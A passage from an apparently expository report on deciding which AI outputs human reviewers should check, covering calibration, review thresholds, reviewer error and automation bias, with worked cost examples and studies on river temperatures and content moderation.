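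Better resolution also changes how much hiring more reviewers is worth. At 1,000 reviews, the 3% and 17% split doesn't change which outputs reviewers check, but it raises the value of the next review from $8 to $13.60. Above 2,500 reviews, the split lowers that value from $8 to $2.40, so the organisation no longer needs the extra staff.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares expanding capacity with improving prediction by using a prediction-access ratio, the gain from more capacity divided by the gain from better prediction. At 2,500 reviews, adding 1,500 would catch 150 more faults and the split would catch 105 more, so the ratio is 1.43. The paper recommends expanding capacity if its cost, divided by the cost of better prediction, is below this ratio. The extra reviews cost $6,000, so the organisation should hire more reviewers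 if the signal behind the split costs more than $4,200 a batch.

That rule compares gains per dollar, which suits small steps or a tight budget. An organisation that could afford either option should compare net savings instead. Hiring saves $6,000 after wages, and the split saves $8,400 minus the price of the signal, so the signal is better only if it costs less than $2,400.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues studied public programmes that search for the people most in need. In their mathematical model and in records of German jobseekers, extra capacity usually helped more than an equal-sized improvement in prediction, unless the predictions explained almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. This is only weak evidence about AI outputs. A percentage point of capacity and a percentage point of explained variation can cost very different amounts. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation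 Problems* (2026) also cautions that results from such simplified models may not carry over to real programmes.

### Measuring a score at the capacity in use

AUROC can be a poor guide to how many faults a team of a given size will catch. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove that the share of faults caught, averaged over every capacity from 0% to 100%, equals f/2 + (1 − f) × AUROC, where f is the base rate. In the running example, this average is 0.041 + 0.918 × 0.807 = 0.78. But a team that can check only 10% of the outputs catches 400 of the 820 faults, or 49%. The average is higher because it gives a team that can check 80% of outputs as much weight as one that can check 5%.

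Gulati and Wunder compared two scores for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open language model, on school mathematics problems. One was the model's own probability that its answer was right, and the other came from a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Their AUROCs were 0.873 and 0.858 respectively, a difference within the margin of error. But when reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, they found 40% of the errors using the probe and 31% using the model's own probability. When they could check 20%, the probe no longer had a clear advantage.

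A large gain in AUROC can bring only a modest reduction in missed corrections. *Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) studied accounting software in which bookkeepers check the AI's entries. The AI's raw confidence had an AUROC of 0.662 for predicting which entries they would correct, and recalibration raised it only to 0.672. A second model trained on the software's logs reached 0.845. When 20% of entries were sent to bookkeepers, 36.3% of the necessary corrections went unreviewed with raw confidence and 29.1% with the second model. Sinha and Pandey credit the improvement to better calibration, but because the number of reviews was the same, it could only have come from better ranking of the entries.

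In *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), three small open models answered about 6,100 questions that required calculations from company filings, and got 30% to 40% of them wrong. The table shows the share of all errors that reviewers would catch by checking 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers. "Self-assessment" is the model's probability that its answer is true, and "combined outputs" combines this with the probabilities of the words it wrote.

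| Model | Self-assessment | Combined outputs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22%, 37%, 50% | 22%, 38%, 51% | 27%, 45%, 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21%, 36%, 48% | 22%, 38%, 51% | 22%, 38%, 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18%, 32%, 44% | 21%, 38%, 53% | 26%, 44%, 58% |

Reviewing more answers brings diminishing returns. For Qwen3-8B, which was wrong on 30% of the questions, if the probe were used to choose which answers to review, reviewers would find errors in about 80% of the first tenth, 50–60% of the second and 40% of the third. If each error cost $80, a review in the third group would still prevent about $31 of losses, so a company paying $4 a review should hire enough reviewers to check well over 30% of answers.

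For Llama, the probe caught no more errors than the combined outputs, but it caught different ones. Some errors are hard to notice because the model gives the same wrong answer every time. At 20% review capacity, the probe caught 26% of these errors, compared with 11% for the combined outputs. That would matter to a company whose staff already question hesitant answers.

Probes need access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. Wang's also worked much less well on a second set of financial questions than on the set used for training. Gulati and Wunder had similar trouble when they moved probes between sets of mathematics problems, although they also changed other settings.

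### Unequal stakes

Calibration matters again when faults differ in cost. Suppose a fault in a letter costs $800 and a fault in a chat reply costs $80. A letter with a 4% true probability of a fault has an expected loss of $32, and a chat reply with a 25% probability has an expected loss of $20. If the reviewer has time to check only one, it should be the letter. But if the letter's probability is estimated at 2%, its expected loss appears to be $16, and the reviewer checks the chat reply instead. This mistake costs $12 on average, even though the estimates correctly ranked the chat reply as more likely to be faulty.

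An error that shrinks every probability by the same factor does no harm here, because it doesn't change the order of review. If a model halved both probabilities, the expected losses would appear to be $16 and $10, and the letter would still come first. The understating model, however, reports two fifths of the true rate in band B but five eighths in band C. Suppose faults in some of band B's outputs cost $400. Reviewing one of these outputs prevents an average loss of $40, compared with $32 for an ordinary output in band C. Using the model's figures, the organisation would estimate these losses at $16 and $20, and would wrongly review the band C output first.

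Review time can change the order too. If the letter takes ten minutes to check and the chat reply takes two, reviewers prevent $3.20 of losses a minute on the letter and $10 a minute on the chat reply, so they should check the chat reply first. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) reports that Meta orders its content moderation queues in a similar way, using a post's predicted views, the predicted severity of the violation and the time a review takes.

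Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, add the question of whether a reviewer can correct the fault. Their formula is

review value = r × c × h / q

where r is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it, h is the harm it would do, and q is the cost of the review (elsewhere in the running example, q is the fault probability). Ranking by r alone is enough only if the other three are the same for every answer. Once they differ, the size of r matters as well as its order.

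Park and colleagues tested the formula on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, after deliberately inserting errors into half of them. They used five kinds of error, from altered numbers to overstated conclusions, and assigned each kind values for c and h by hand. Reviewers could check 20% of the answers, or 144. Ranking by risk left 60.5% of the errors unreviewed, and ranking by review value left 60.0%. Because 144 reviews can catch at most 144 of the 360 errors, at least 60% had to go unreviewed, so ranking by review value had little room to improve on ranking by risk.

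After repair, ranking by risk left 88.1% of the errors uncorrected, while ranking by review value left 71.6%. Reviewers would correct about 43 errors with the first ranking and 102 with the second.

The size of this gain depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. They decided which errors counted as repairable largely by type, and c also depended on type. When they raised the two ratings behind c by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The test also gave reviewers no credit for recognising a wrong answer and withholding it without correcting it. In the running example, withholding a faulty output prevents the loss, so c would be the same for every output and would not affect the order. When the researchers weighted each error by h, ranking by review value also left more harm unreviewed, because it passed over serious errors that were hard to fix. An organisation that can block an output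 should therefore be wary of giving c much weight.

### Queues merged from several models

Combining outputs from two models can produce a bad review queue even if each model ranks its own outputs well. Suppose two departments each produce a batch like the one in the running example and share 2,000 reviews. One department uses the understating model and the other uses the overstating model. The best choice is reviewing band C from both departments, at a total cost of $75,200.

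The first department's understating model assigns only 25% to its band C, while the second department's overstating model assigns 30% to its band B. In a merged queue, reviewers would check the first department's risky outputs only after finishing the second department's bands C and B. All 2,000 reviews would go to the second department, and the total cost would be $99,200. Recalibrating either model would recover the $24,000 at this capacity. Giving each department its own 1,000 reviews would also recover it, but fixed shares work badly when one department starts producing more faults than the other.

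Meta used separate models for hate speech, nudity and other violations, and at first gave each type of violation a fixed share of its reviewers. This adapted poorly when the mix of violations changed. Meta later used a single model for all types, but it was less precise on some types than the specialised models. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes the system that replaced it, which rescales the scores of many models so that they are comparable. The system updates the scales every five minutes from reviewers' decisions, and sends some posts to reviewers partly to learn how reliable each model is.

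In a test in August 2021, the new system increased the value of the reviewed content, measured by severity and expected views, by 13% with the same number of reviewers. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%. Getting the same result from the old system would have taken Meta about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year, roughly the work of 390 full-time staff. Along with the change in calibration, the new system brought back the specialised models and learned from new violations faster, so the test doesn't show how much calibration contributed.

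### Forecasting how much capacity to buy

A manager who plans staffing needs totals, which a ranking alone can't provide. *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients* describes the same need in hospitals, where bed planners care less about whether a particular patient will need a bed than about how many patients will. Adding up the individual probabilities gives the expected number. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* tested forecasts built from predictions for individual surgical patients at three hospital sites in the UK. The one-day-ahead forecasts did better than the existing planning system at two sites but worse at the third.

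In the running example, the understating model forecasts 430 faults and the overstating model forecasts 1,840, while the true number is 820. If faults occur independently, chance would rarely move the true number by more than about 50, so miscalibration causes nearly all of the error in these forecasts.

The same errors distort how much a manager will pay for more reviews. Suppose the organisation has capacity for 1,000 reviews and can buy more as overtime at $10 each. A review in band B prevents $8 of losses, so overtime isn't worthwhile. A manager who trusted the overstating model's estimate of $24 would buy 3,000 reviews and lose $6,000. The understating model's estimate is $3.20, so a manager who trusted it would turn down extra reviewers at $4 a review. That would give up a saving of $12,000 a batch, the same amount the organisation lost by using this model to set its review threshold.

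## When reviewers make mistakes

The reviewers in the running example have so far caught every fault sent to them. Suppose they catch only a share d. A review still costs $4, but it now prevents an average loss of q × d × L instead of q × L, because some faults pass the reviewer and reach the customer anyway. Reviewing therefore pays only when q × d × L is greater than C, or

q > α/d

The threshold for review rises from 5% to 8.3% if reviewers catch 60% of faults, and to 12.5% if they catch 40%. Band B, where 10% of outputs are faulty, is worth reviewing only if reviewers catch more than half of the faults.

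Recalibrating the understating model was worth $12,000 because it added band B to the queue, where each review saved $4 after its cost. At d = 0.6, a review in band B prevents $4.80 of losses but saves only 80 cents after its cost, so recalibration is worth $2,400. At d = 0.4, the review prevents $3.20 of losses, which is less than it costs. The organisation should then release band B, as it would if it trusted the understating model.

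| Share of faults caught (d) | Threshold | Lowest total cost | Gain from recalibrating the understating model | Gain from recalibrating the overstating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $25,600 | $12,000 | $0 |
| 0.8 | 6.25% | $36,800 | $7,200 | $0 |
| 0.6 | 8.3% | $48,000 | $2,400 | $0 |
| 0.4 | 12.5% | $56,800 | $0 | $2,400 |

The last row reverses the earlier advice about which model to recalibrate. The overstating model gives band B a score of 30%, above the 12.5% threshold, but the true rate is only 10%. An organisation that trusted this model would waste $2,400 on reviewing the band. It would waste the same amount with a perfectly calibrated score if it kept its threshold at 5% and ignored its reviewers' mistakes.

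Better resolution can become more valuable when reviewers are imperfect. Splitting band B into halves with fault rates of 3% and 17% saved $2,400 with perfect reviewers. At d = 0.6 it saves $3,840, because each review of the safer half now prevents only $1.44 of losses. (When review capacity is fixed, a value of d that is the same for every output doesn't change the order of review.)

### Wrong rejections and replaced answers

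Reviewers also reject sound outputs. If they reject a share w of them, and each wrong rejection costs R, the threshold becomes

q > (C + w × R) / (d × L + w × R)

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faults but also reject 5% of sound outputs, and each wrong rejection costs $20 in rework. The threshold rises from 8.3% to 10.2%, just above the fault rate of band B. Even this modest rate of wrong rejections removes the remaining $2,400 of value from recalibrating the understating model.

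In some workflows the reviewer's own answer replaces the AI's, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis or a moderator gives a verdict. Yu and colleagues prove a simple break-even rule for this case. Deferral changes nothing outside the queue. Inside it, the AI would have been right on a share 1 − r of the outputs, where r is the queue's fault rate, and the reviewer is right on a share a. Accuracy therefore rises only if

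a > 1 − r

In other words, the reviewer must be more accurate than the AI on the deferred outputs. The paper tests this with simulated reviewers in the river-temperature study described under "What measured comparisons show".

In the running example, bands B and C together contain 700 faults in 4,000 outputs, so the AI is right on 82.5% of them. Reviewers who are right 85% of the time would add 100 correct answers overall. They would add 250 in band C, where the AI is right on 60%, but lose 150 in band B, where it is right on 90%. The organisation would therefore get more correct answers by sending only band C to reviewers.

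Review can still save money when it lowers accuracy. A reviewer who catches 90% of the faults in band B but rejects 15% of the sound outputs is right 85.5% of the time, which is less accurate than releasing everything. If a missed fault costs $80 and a wrong rejection costs $20, each check by that reviewer still saves 50 cents on average.

### Rare faults

Calculations like these usually treat d as a fixed number. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, sets the chance that a reviewer corrects a flagged error at 60%, 80% or 100%. Experiments on people suggest that this chance depends on how common errors are and on what information the reviewer has received from the machine.

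People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in 50% of searches and 30% when they appeared in 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a working clinic. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into a hospital's normal screening, which raised the rate of cancer among the images only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists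 had missed in the clinic.

The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew that the later session was a study. But Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have reduced the difference they found.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. In reviews, d and w therefore tend to fall together. In the mammogram study, false positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, but the difference could be due to chance.

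The effect in the meta-analysis was large, and professionals were no less prone to it than novices. But smaller studies found bigger effects, so selective publication may have exaggerated the average. Telling people after every item whether they were right made the effect stronger, probably because they kept seeing how rare targets were. Reviewers of AI outputs rarely get immediate feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on them.

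Reviewers may also miss very rare kinds of fault, even in a queue where faults are common overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from an airport-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who sees wrong prices every day may miss a dangerous dosage that appears once a year.

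Researchers disagree about how easily the effect can be removed. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that most of the extra misses disappeared when people could correct their last response, which suggests that many were hasty slips. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared prevalences of 10% and 50% in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and attributed the misses to wandering attention. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn. An undo button is easy to try, but an organisation shouldn't assume that it will fix the problem.

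### Leaning on the machine's answer

Reviewers usually see the AI's answer before forming their own. They may then accept it and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that this bias persists with new AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand to imitate common AI mistakes. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when noticing them required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

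The rarity of errors can't explain that last figure, because four of the seven suggestions that counted towards the results were wrong. With a cost ratio of 0.05, the threshold is 6.1% at a catch rate of 82% and 16% at a catch rate of 31%. Band B would be worth reviewing if its faults were typing errors but not if they were errors of interpretation. The rate of wrong rejections varied just as much. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules well, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

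Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. When participants had to supply the right number after rejecting a wrong one, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which is some evidence that reviewers don't adjust their scrutiny quickly. But three examples are very few compared with what a reviewer sees over months in the same job.

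To separate automation bias from task difficulty, researchers need to compare how well people do with and without the AI's answer. *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) makes this comparison for people looking for defects in video games. On items the AI misjudged, testers were right 32.2% of the time on their own and 20.3% of the time with the AI's help.

An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews, found much larger effects in 27 radiologists. When the AI suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated, and its first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would trust it.

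Training doesn't necessarily protect people from AI errors either. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Reviewers may make fewer mistakes if they look for the answer themselves before seeing the AI's. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, compared showing a computer's marks on a mammogram from the start with showing them only after people had searched for themselves. People missed fewer cancers when they searched first, without raising more false alarms. A reviewer can't always work this way, because a letter or a summary has to be read before it can be checked. But a reviewer could look up a figure before seeing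 the AI's version.

### When the model abstains

Withholding doubtful answers should prevent automation bias. Simulations of deferral usually assume that when the AI withholds an answer, people decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 US clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each cause has its own standard treatment. Each clinician saw nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of an AI model's predictions and 134 to see only some. Where the AI was mostly wrong, the second group saw the message "the model defers to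 you" instead of a prediction. Beforehand, they had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
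| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their usual level. But clinicians still failed to give 42% of the needed treatments, about as many as when they saw the wrong predictions. The difference from the 31% without AI was statistically significant, although the difference in overall accuracy (55% against 62%) was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still shown drew their attention to other causes.

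If we count a missed treatment as a missed fault, d falls from 0.69 to 0.58. In the running example, that would reduce the value of recalibrating the understating model from $4,560 to $1,920. The comparison is rough. The clinicians decided on treatments in an online survey and weren't checking an AI's text. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may have contributed. The researchers also used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which no real system could do.

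Experience with such tools may matter. Clinicians who had never used one in their practice failed to give needed treatments 13 percentage points more often when predictions were withheld than when they had no AI. For clinicians who had used one, the difference was 2 points. The study was too small to test this gap between the groups properly, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and more men.

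Deferral is still worthwhile here under the break-even rule, because the AI was right on only about 10% of the predictions it withheld, while clinicians are right 55% of the time. Plans for deferral should assume that 55% rather than the 62% clinicians achieve on their own.

### False alarms

A low threshold fills the queue with sound outputs, and reviewers who keep finding nothing wrong may stop looking carefully. Roulston and Smith add this problem to the cost-loss model in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They estimate that answering the boy's cry cost the villagers $60 in lost work and that a wolf would have eaten $600 worth of sheep, which gives a cost ratio of 0.1. The boy was therefore right to call at a 10% chance of a wolf, even though up to nine in ten of his calls would then be false, but he wrongly assumed that the villagers would keep coming.

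In the simplest version of their model, the share of people who act on a warning equals the warning threshold, so if the forecaster warns only at a probability of 50% or more, half of people respond. Lowering the threshold produces more warnings, but fewer people respond to each one. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and protection is very cheap, the average cost is lowest at a threshold of 1/√3, or about 58%. The best threshold is almost the same at the running example's cost ratio of 0.05, where it is more than ten times the usual threshold.

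That figure depends heavily on how people are assumed to respond to false alarms. With a cost ratio of 0.01 and people who are only slightly put off by false alarms, raising the threshold from 1% to the best value, about 30%, cuts the average cost by more than half. When events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because hardly any forecasts are certain enough to make people act. Roulston and Smith acknowledge that the real relationship between false alarms and compliance is "poorly understood".

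Reviewers are paid to open every output in the queue, but they can still skim it. The organisation then pays the $4 and gets little in return.

### How the score changes the catch rate

If d depends on the mix of outputs in the queue, comparing each band's fault rate with α/d is not enough. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of faults when they see only band C, where 40% of outputs are faulty, but 60% when they see bands B and C together, where 17.5% are faulty. The total cost is $48,000 if they review both bands and $40,800 if they review only band C, even though band B looks worth reviewing at d = 0.6. The extra faults caught in band B don't make up for the additional ones missed in band C.

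Recalibrating the understating model would then cost the organisation $7,200 a batch, because it would lengthen the queue from 1,000 outputs to 4,000. At $3 a review, recalibrating the overstating model would instead shorten the queue by removing band A, which would raise the share of faulty outputs in the queue from 8.2% to 17.5%.

Better resolution can shorten the queue and raise the share of faulty outputs in it. With the 3% and 17% split of band B, reviewers would check 2,500 outputs, of which 26% are faulty. If d stayed at 0.6, the total cost would fall from $48,000 to $44,160. If the higher share of faulty outputs raised d to 0.7, the total cost would fall to $38,920, and the split would save more than twice as much.

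These catch rates are invented, and the evidence for them is indirect. None of the experiments above changed the score that selects the outputs and then measured how many faults the reviewers caught. Most studies in the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues compared a prevalence of 2% to 5% with one of about 50%, and few covered the range of the example's queues, 10% to 30%. If d rose, reviewers would probably also wrongly reject more outputs, which would cancel part of the gain.

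Calibration may affect the catch rate more directly if reviewers can see the stated probabilities. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of missing a fault falls exponentially with time spent. A reviewer who minimises total cost, including the cost of missed faults, then catches a share 1 − t/b of faults, where b is the reviewer's estimate of the fault rate and t is the rate below which checking isn't worth any time.

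If t is 2%, a reviewer who knows that band B has a fault rate of 10% will catch 80% of its faults. A reviewer who believes the understating model's figure of 4% will stop sooner and catch only 50%.

Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each of a series of financial briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, no briefs went out with a wrong figure. The experiment used a single AI model with explicit instructions about costs, so it doesn't establish that people would react as strongly.

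An organisation can measure d by planting known faults in the queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 69%. Band B stops being worth reviewing at a catch rate of about 50%, so the organisation would need several hundred planted faults to be reasonably sure whether to review it. It should repeat the test after changing the score or the threshold, since either change can affect how carefully reviewers look.

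## What measured comparisons show

The prices in the running example are invented, so they can't show whether recalibration or a better score saves more than it costs in practice. Two recent studies, one on river temperatures and the other on content moderation, set prices for reviews and mistakes and compared several scores at those prices. Other studies have tested whether language models act sensibly on their own probabilities, which matters to any organisation that lets the model decide when to defer.

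### River temperatures

Yu and colleagues studied a site on the Columbia River, where water above 18°C can harm migrating salmon. A classifier used weather and river-flow readings to predict whether the water was above 18°C on each day from August to November. It was trained on data from before 2011 and was right on 92.7% of the 1,208 test days, which were from 2015 onward. The researchers then compared policies for choosing which predictions an expert should check. They counted a missed warm day as a loss of 100 units, a false alarm as 3 and a review as 1. In the main comparison, the expert was always right.

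A miss is more serious than a false alarm, so the threshold for review depends on the prediction. When the classifier predicts a cool day, the only possible mistake is a miss, and review is worthwhile if the probability of error is above 1/100. When it predicts a warm day, the only possible mistake is a false alarm, and the threshold is 1/3.

The simplest policy, plain confidence, takes the error probability straight from the classifier's output. The alternative, a learned risk score, came from a small model trained to predict the classifier's errors from six kinds of signal, including the confidence itself, disagreement among the classifier's component models, and how unusual the day's readings were. The learned score ranked errors better, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869 for plain confidence, but its total cost was higher, at 0.567 a day against 0.416. These totals include the cost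 of both the reviews and the remaining mistakes.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Reviews | Mistakes | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 31% | 0.310 | 0.106 | 0.416 |
| Learned risk score | 44% | 0.440 | 0.127 | 0.567 |
| No reviews, alarm threshold set by the costs | 0% | 0 | 0.596 | 0.596 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

Extra reviews account for 0.13 of the 0.151 difference between the two scores. Yu and colleagues point out that the learned score had to detect error probabilities of around 1% after training on only 1,195 days, about 98 of them errors. Losses from mistakes were also slightly higher with the learned score, even though more days went to the expert, so at this user's thresholds it was a worse guide to which days needed review than plain confidence, despite its higher AUROC. The difference in losses from mistakes is small enough to be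 chance, since it comes to about 25 units over the whole test, or eight false alarms.

Plain confidence saved only 0.18 a day, and the learned score only 0.03, compared with the policy that uses no reviewers and instead raises the alarm at a lower probability. An older hand-built score caught 93% of the classifier's errors, but it sent 75% of days to the expert and cost 1.244 a day, more than reviewing everything.

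The learned score was much more useful when the classifier's probabilities were bad. With a deliberately overconfident classifier, the daily cost was 1.478 using plain confidence and 0.566 using the learned score. But only the learned score had been trained on records of past errors, so recalibration alone might have reduced the cost as much. To test this, Yu and colleagues trained a recalibrator on the same records, using only the classifier's confidence and predicted answer as inputs.

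On 12 other classifiers, the learned score and the recalibrator each cost less than plain confidence in six cases. The learned score cost less than the recalibrator in seven of the 12, but by at most 0.017 a day, while the recalibrator's largest advantage was 0.109 a day. On average, the recalibrator cost 0.008 a day less, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.017. The test therefore detected no saving from the additional signals.

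Recalibrating to the true fault rates cannot raise the average cost, but the recalibrator did not lower it for half of the classifiers. A likely reason is that the threshold was 1%, and about a thousand days contain too few errors to estimate such small probabilities well.

A classifier's ECE predicted poorly how much the learned score would save. Across 13 classifiers, the correlation between the two was 0.28, so ECE accounted for about 8% of the variation in savings. The rank correlation was higher, at 0.43, but its confidence interval included zero. The formula for calibration regret implies a weak correlation like this.

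Whether deferral was worthwhile also depended on the penalty for a miss. At 5 units, the learned score led to a slightly higher loss than acting on every prediction without review (0.275 against 0.268). At 10 units, its loss was 19% lower than without review. When the researchers fixed the number of reviews instead, one score had the lowest loss with 5–10% of days reviewed, another at 15–20% and a third at 30–50%.

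Yu and colleagues also simulated an expert who gives wrong answers at random. The classifier was right on 93.05% of the days that the learned score deferred, so the expert had to be right more often than that for reviews to raise overall accuracy. Overall accuracy was 92.7% without reviews, 91.3% with an expert who was right 90% of the time, and 93.6% with one who was right 95% of the time. A straight line between the two results with reviews crosses 92.7% at an expert accuracy of about 93%, as predicted.

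This result confirms the arithmetic, but the simulation leaves out that real experts probably make more mistakes on hard cases. With an expert who was right only 70% of the time, even a policy that allowed for the expert's mistakes cost 1.563 a day. Having no expert and lowering the alarm threshold would have cost less.

None of these results carried over to new rivers. At ten other stations, the classifier was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but the policy based on plain confidence sent only 8% to 36% of days to the expert and never had the lowest cost. A safeguard raised the estimated risk when a day's readings were unlike the training data, but it flagged every day at every station, so the expert had to check them all. Checking every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only with an expert who made no mistakes and had unlimited time. When an expert who was right 95% of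 the time checked half of the days, the learned score reduced the average daily cost only from 1.865 to 1.773. An organisation that starts using its AI system for a new kind of work could face the same problem, so it should check a sample of the new work before relying on the old probabilities.

The study shows that using a score with a higher AUROC can cost more, but it is weak evidence of how much more. Yu and colleagues chose the prices for illustration, and one extra missed day would add 0.083 to the daily cost, more than half the difference in daily cost between the two scores. The task was also easy. A model given only the month was right on 94.1% of days, more often than the classifier.

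### Content moderation

Bachar and colleagues compared their second model, which estimates whether a language model's verdict on a post is correct, with simpler scores based on the probabilities the language model assigns to its possible answers. The main test for each language model used about 900 verdicts on English texts, deliberately including 150 wrong ones.

The published savings are large. For OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the best simple score sent 331 verdicts to moderators at an expected cost of $132, slightly more than the $127 cost of never reviewing. The second model sent 148 verdicts at a cost of $38 and raised the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.935.

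For GPT-4o, the AUROC barely changed (0.903 to 0.906), but the number of reviews fell from 275 to 151 and the published cost fell from $74 to $51. Bachar and colleagues attribute savings like this to better calibration, which they say reduces false alarms while still detecting errors. Because the AUROC was almost the same, a change in where the threshold fell is indeed a more likely cause than better ranking. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on a set of videos, reviews fell from 90 to 20 and the published cost from $51 to $40, even though the AUROC fell from 0.752 to 0.683.

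These costs are lower than they should be, however, because the paper's formula appears to credit each caught error twice. With C for the price of a review and L for the loss from a released error, the formula is

published cost = L × errors released + (C − L) × errors caught + C × correct verdicts reviewed

The total cost would be L for each released error plus C for each review. The formula also subtracts L for each caught error, even though the first term already excludes caught errors. As a result, the published total for GPT-4o-mini is $38, although its 148 reviews alone cost about $80 at the paper's prices.

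The steps below calculate the plain expense from the published figures. The calculation is this report's and does not appear in the paper.

1. Never reviewing releases 150 errors and costs $127, so L = $127 / 150 = $0.847. The paper's cost ratio is 0.64, so C = 0.64 × $0.847 = $0.542.
2. The errors released are 150 minus the errors caught. Substituting this into the formula gives: published cost = $127 + C × reviews − 2 × L × errors caught.
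3. For GPT-4o-mini with the second model, $38 = $127 + $80.20 − $1.693 × errors caught. The number of errors caught is therefore $169.20 / $1.693, or about 100.
4. The plain expense is 50 released errors at $0.847 plus 148 reviews at $0.542, which comes to about $123.

The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Language model and score | Reviews | Errors caught | Reviews that found an error | Published cost | Plain expense |
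|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, never reviewing | 0 | 0 | – | $127 | $127 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best simple score | 331 | 103 | 31% | $132 | $219 |
| GPT-4o-mini, second model | 148 | 100 | 68% | $38 | $123 |
| GPT-4o, best simple score | 275 | 119 | 43% | $74 | $175 |
| GPT-4o, second model | 151 | 93 | 62% | $51 | $130 |

With the second model, the plain expense is about the same as the cost of never reviewing. At a cost ratio of 0.64, reviews pay for themselves only if at least 64% of them find an error. With the second model, the share that do just reaches 64% for GPT-4o-mini and falls just short for GPT-4o. Across the seven language models in the text test, the plain expense ranges from $123 to $164, and only GPT-4o-mini's is below $127. On the videos, where never reviewing cost $42, it ranges from about $42 to $64.

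The second model is still much better than the simple scores. It saves $97 for GPT-4o-mini, slightly more than the published savings, and $45 for GPT-4o, about twice the published savings. But most of the savings come from cancelling reviews that should never have taken place. For GPT-4o, the shorter review queue also caught about 26 fewer errors.

The double credit may also have led to too many reviews. Bachar and colleagues chose each threshold by minimising their formula, which makes a review look worthwhile at an error probability of 32% instead of 64%. If they had minimised the actual expense instead, the second model would probably have sent fewer verdicts to review and might have saved more than $4.

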